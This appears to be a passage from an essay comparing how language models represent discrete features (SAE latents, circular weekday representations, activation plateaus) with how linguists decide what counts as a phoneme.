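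The effects of exchanges are more informative. If the same change to the activation turns blue into red for squares, circles and triangles, the description with six latents captures a regularity that the other description misses. Duanmu discusses a similar proposal from 1992 by the linguist Benjamin Ao, who would split the [ts] of *cats* into two sounds because the plural adds [s] to *cat*, but leave the [ts] at the start of Chinese words whole because no grammatical rule divides it. Duanmu objects that German [ts] sometimes contains a grammatical boundary and sometimes doesn't, so Ao's proposal gives no single answer. The same problem could arise if a model treated *blue* and *square* separately in one task and as a fixed combination in another.

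Another candidate is stability. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026) hypothesizes that an atomic set of features exists, and therefore predicts that as SAEs get larger, they will recover a growing set of features that stay the same from one size to the next. It reports this pattern in two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller percentage of their latents across seeds. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the number of shared latents could still rise, for example from 6,000 (60% of 10,000) to 16,000 (40% of 40,000).

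Stability helps reject latents that depend on chance, but a stable latent can still be wrong. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the random seed, so many SAEs could learn the same absorbed latent. A researcher would also need to measure the effects of exchanges, as Duanmu combines economy with measurements of speech.

### Are some features continuous?

The rival analyses so far have all consisted of discrete units, but features may also vary continuously or need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for sums like "two days after Monday".

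On an ideal circle, day number *k* lies at the point

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

and moving forward by one day means turning by a seventh of a circle, or about 51 degrees. Two days after Saturday is then Monday without any special rule for the end of the week. A single direction can't do this, because it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Nor can one treat the two coordinates as separate features that vary independently, since knowing one leaves at most two possibilities for the other.

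A representation can need two dimensions without being continuous. Seven separate points can lie on a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. A stronger claim is that positions between the points also have meaning, for instance that Monday evening lies partway from Monday to Tuesday. The paper reported that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time.

Smith (2024) raises broader doubts in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions, but questions the strong hypothesis that everything a model computes with is a direction with a single meaning a person can understand. If that hypothesis were true, a large enough list of features would describe the model completely.

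Smith first questions what counts as a single meaning. *Dog* and *greyhound* seem equally simple, but *dog* could be one concept or a collection of breeds. Some directions might also have no meaning in terms of the text, like a variable that counts how often a program has repeated a step. Smith also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit knowledge, which a model may have without storing it anywhere as a separate item. For example, a chess program could move its knights correctly because of many small tendencies, with no single part that represents the rule.

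Smith also argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, so it may differ between contexts. In small Pythia models, some latents seemed to indicate whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task, but had narrower meanings in the texts where they fired most strongly. Linguists similarly have to ask what a sound does in a particular language. In a later comment, Smith wished the title had said that the hypothesis *is* wrong. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, one still has to explain how the feature understands it.

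These objections are strong against the idea of a complete catalogue of units but weaker against the idea that some parts of a model have discrete units, because a language can have clear phonemes even if its speakers sometimes answer with a murmur that has none.

### Why might a network need discrete units?

One argument for discreteness starts from the interference that superposition causes. A network that computes new features from inexact readings of earlier ones could make the errors larger at each layer. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, reason that the network must therefore correct errors. If it does, a small change to an activation should have almost no effect on the output, and they call a range of such changes a plateau.

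To look for plateaus, a researcher can take the activations *a* and *b* for two inputs and move from one to the other in equal steps:

*a*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*a* + *tb*, with *t* going from 0 to 1

After each step, the rest of the network runs as usual and the researcher measures how much the output has changed. If the network treats the difference as continuous, the output should change by a similar amount at each step. If it treats *a* and *b* as two discrete units, the output should stay near its starting value, change quickly somewhere in the middle, and then settle near its final value.

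A jump in a language model's output probabilities isn't enough to show a threshold, because the model's last step can create the jump. Suppose that only *is* and *are* can come next, and that the log odds of *are* rise steadily from −10 to 10 as *t* goes from 0 to 1. The probability of *are* stays below 10% until *t* reaches 0.39 and is above 90% after 0.61. More than half of the change in probability takes place in about a fifth of the distance, although the log odds have no threshold. Researchers should therefore also measure the change in a late layer, before the model computes probabilities.

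Phoneticians run a similar test on listeners. Lu blended recordings of [s] and [ɕ] into an eight-step series and played pairs of sounds two steps apart to 20 Mandarin speakers. The speakers had to say which of the two a third sound matched, so guessing would be right half the time. Lu used a second series, from [f] to [s], as a comparison because those sounds clearly contrast in Mandarin.

| Steps compared | [s] to [ɕ], correct | [f] to [s], correct |
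|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 55% | 70% |
| 2 and 4 | 75% | 83% |
| 3 and 5 | 78% | 82% |
| 4 and 6 | 68% | 68% |
| 5 and 7 | 58% | 56% |
| 6 and 8 | 55% | 47% |

In both series, listeners heard the difference best around one point, as if crossing a boundary between two categories. In a second experiment, Mandarin speakers rated [s] and [ɕ] as more different than Korean speakers did. The two sounds are also in complementary distribution in Korean, but a Korean word can switch between them when its ending changes. Lu concludes that complementary distribution doesn't force speakers to put two sounds in one phoneme. The results count against grouping the palatals with the dentals, but Lu didn't test Chao's preferred grouping with the velars. And because no Korean speakers took the first test, the boundary could partly reflect how the ear responds to these sounds, whatever the listener's language.

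### Does a model's output change gradually or at a threshold?

Language models also have thresholds. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions of activation space where small changes barely affect the output, except at the boundaries, where the output is highly sensitive to them. The regions appear during training and become more distinct with further training and in larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, describe how, as one input's activation is moved toward another's, the later layers may hardly respond for most of the distance and then change suddenly.

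Gupta and colleagues applied this test to the circle of weekdays described earlier, which has seven clusters and a stepwise effect on the output. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activation along it at a constant speed. They mainly used sentences such as *On Monday, she missed her train*, because a question whose answer is a weekday might force the model to select one.

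The result depended heavily on the layer where they made the change. When they moved the activation in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, steps appeared and became sharper from layer to layer. When they moved it in layer 28, close to the output, the response was much smoother. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes on the same kind of circle, also after intervening at a late layer. The thresholds therefore seem to come from the computation between the early and late layers, as one would expect if the network corrects errors.

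Gupta and colleagues also mapped the area around the circle by measuring how much a tiny change at each point affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the areas of low sensitivity extended outwards from the circle like spokes. Mistral 7B gave similar results. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern was clear mainly for changes along the circle.

Next, they looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as *very rainy* shifted it about as far, so this small shift may have nothing to do with time. This weakens the earlier evidence for continuous time.

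When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in *Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves*, the activations stayed near one day's spoke or the other. If the model had averaged the two days, they would have fallen between the spokes. The activations moved towards the centre of the circle as sentences became less certain, and for evenly balanced sentences they were 21–27% closer to it than for certain ones. The model seems to represent the day as a discrete value and certainty as a continuous one. SAE latents and the voicing vector in speech models likewise combine a fixed direction with a variable strength.

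The evidence for seven discrete units has gaps. The researchers guessed the curve between the days, and the network may respond strongly along it only because normal text never produces such activations. Researchers also don't yet know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that normal text produces. Weekdays are also a favourable case, because there are only seven and each has its own word.

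Colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work, would be a harder case because shades vary continuously while a language has only a limited number of common colour words. If a model's response to a gradual change from blue to green had a threshold, a researcher could use the two tests to treat blue and green as separate units. Without a threshold, the researcher could still show that two shades contrast, but the number of units would depend on how finely they chose to divide the range.
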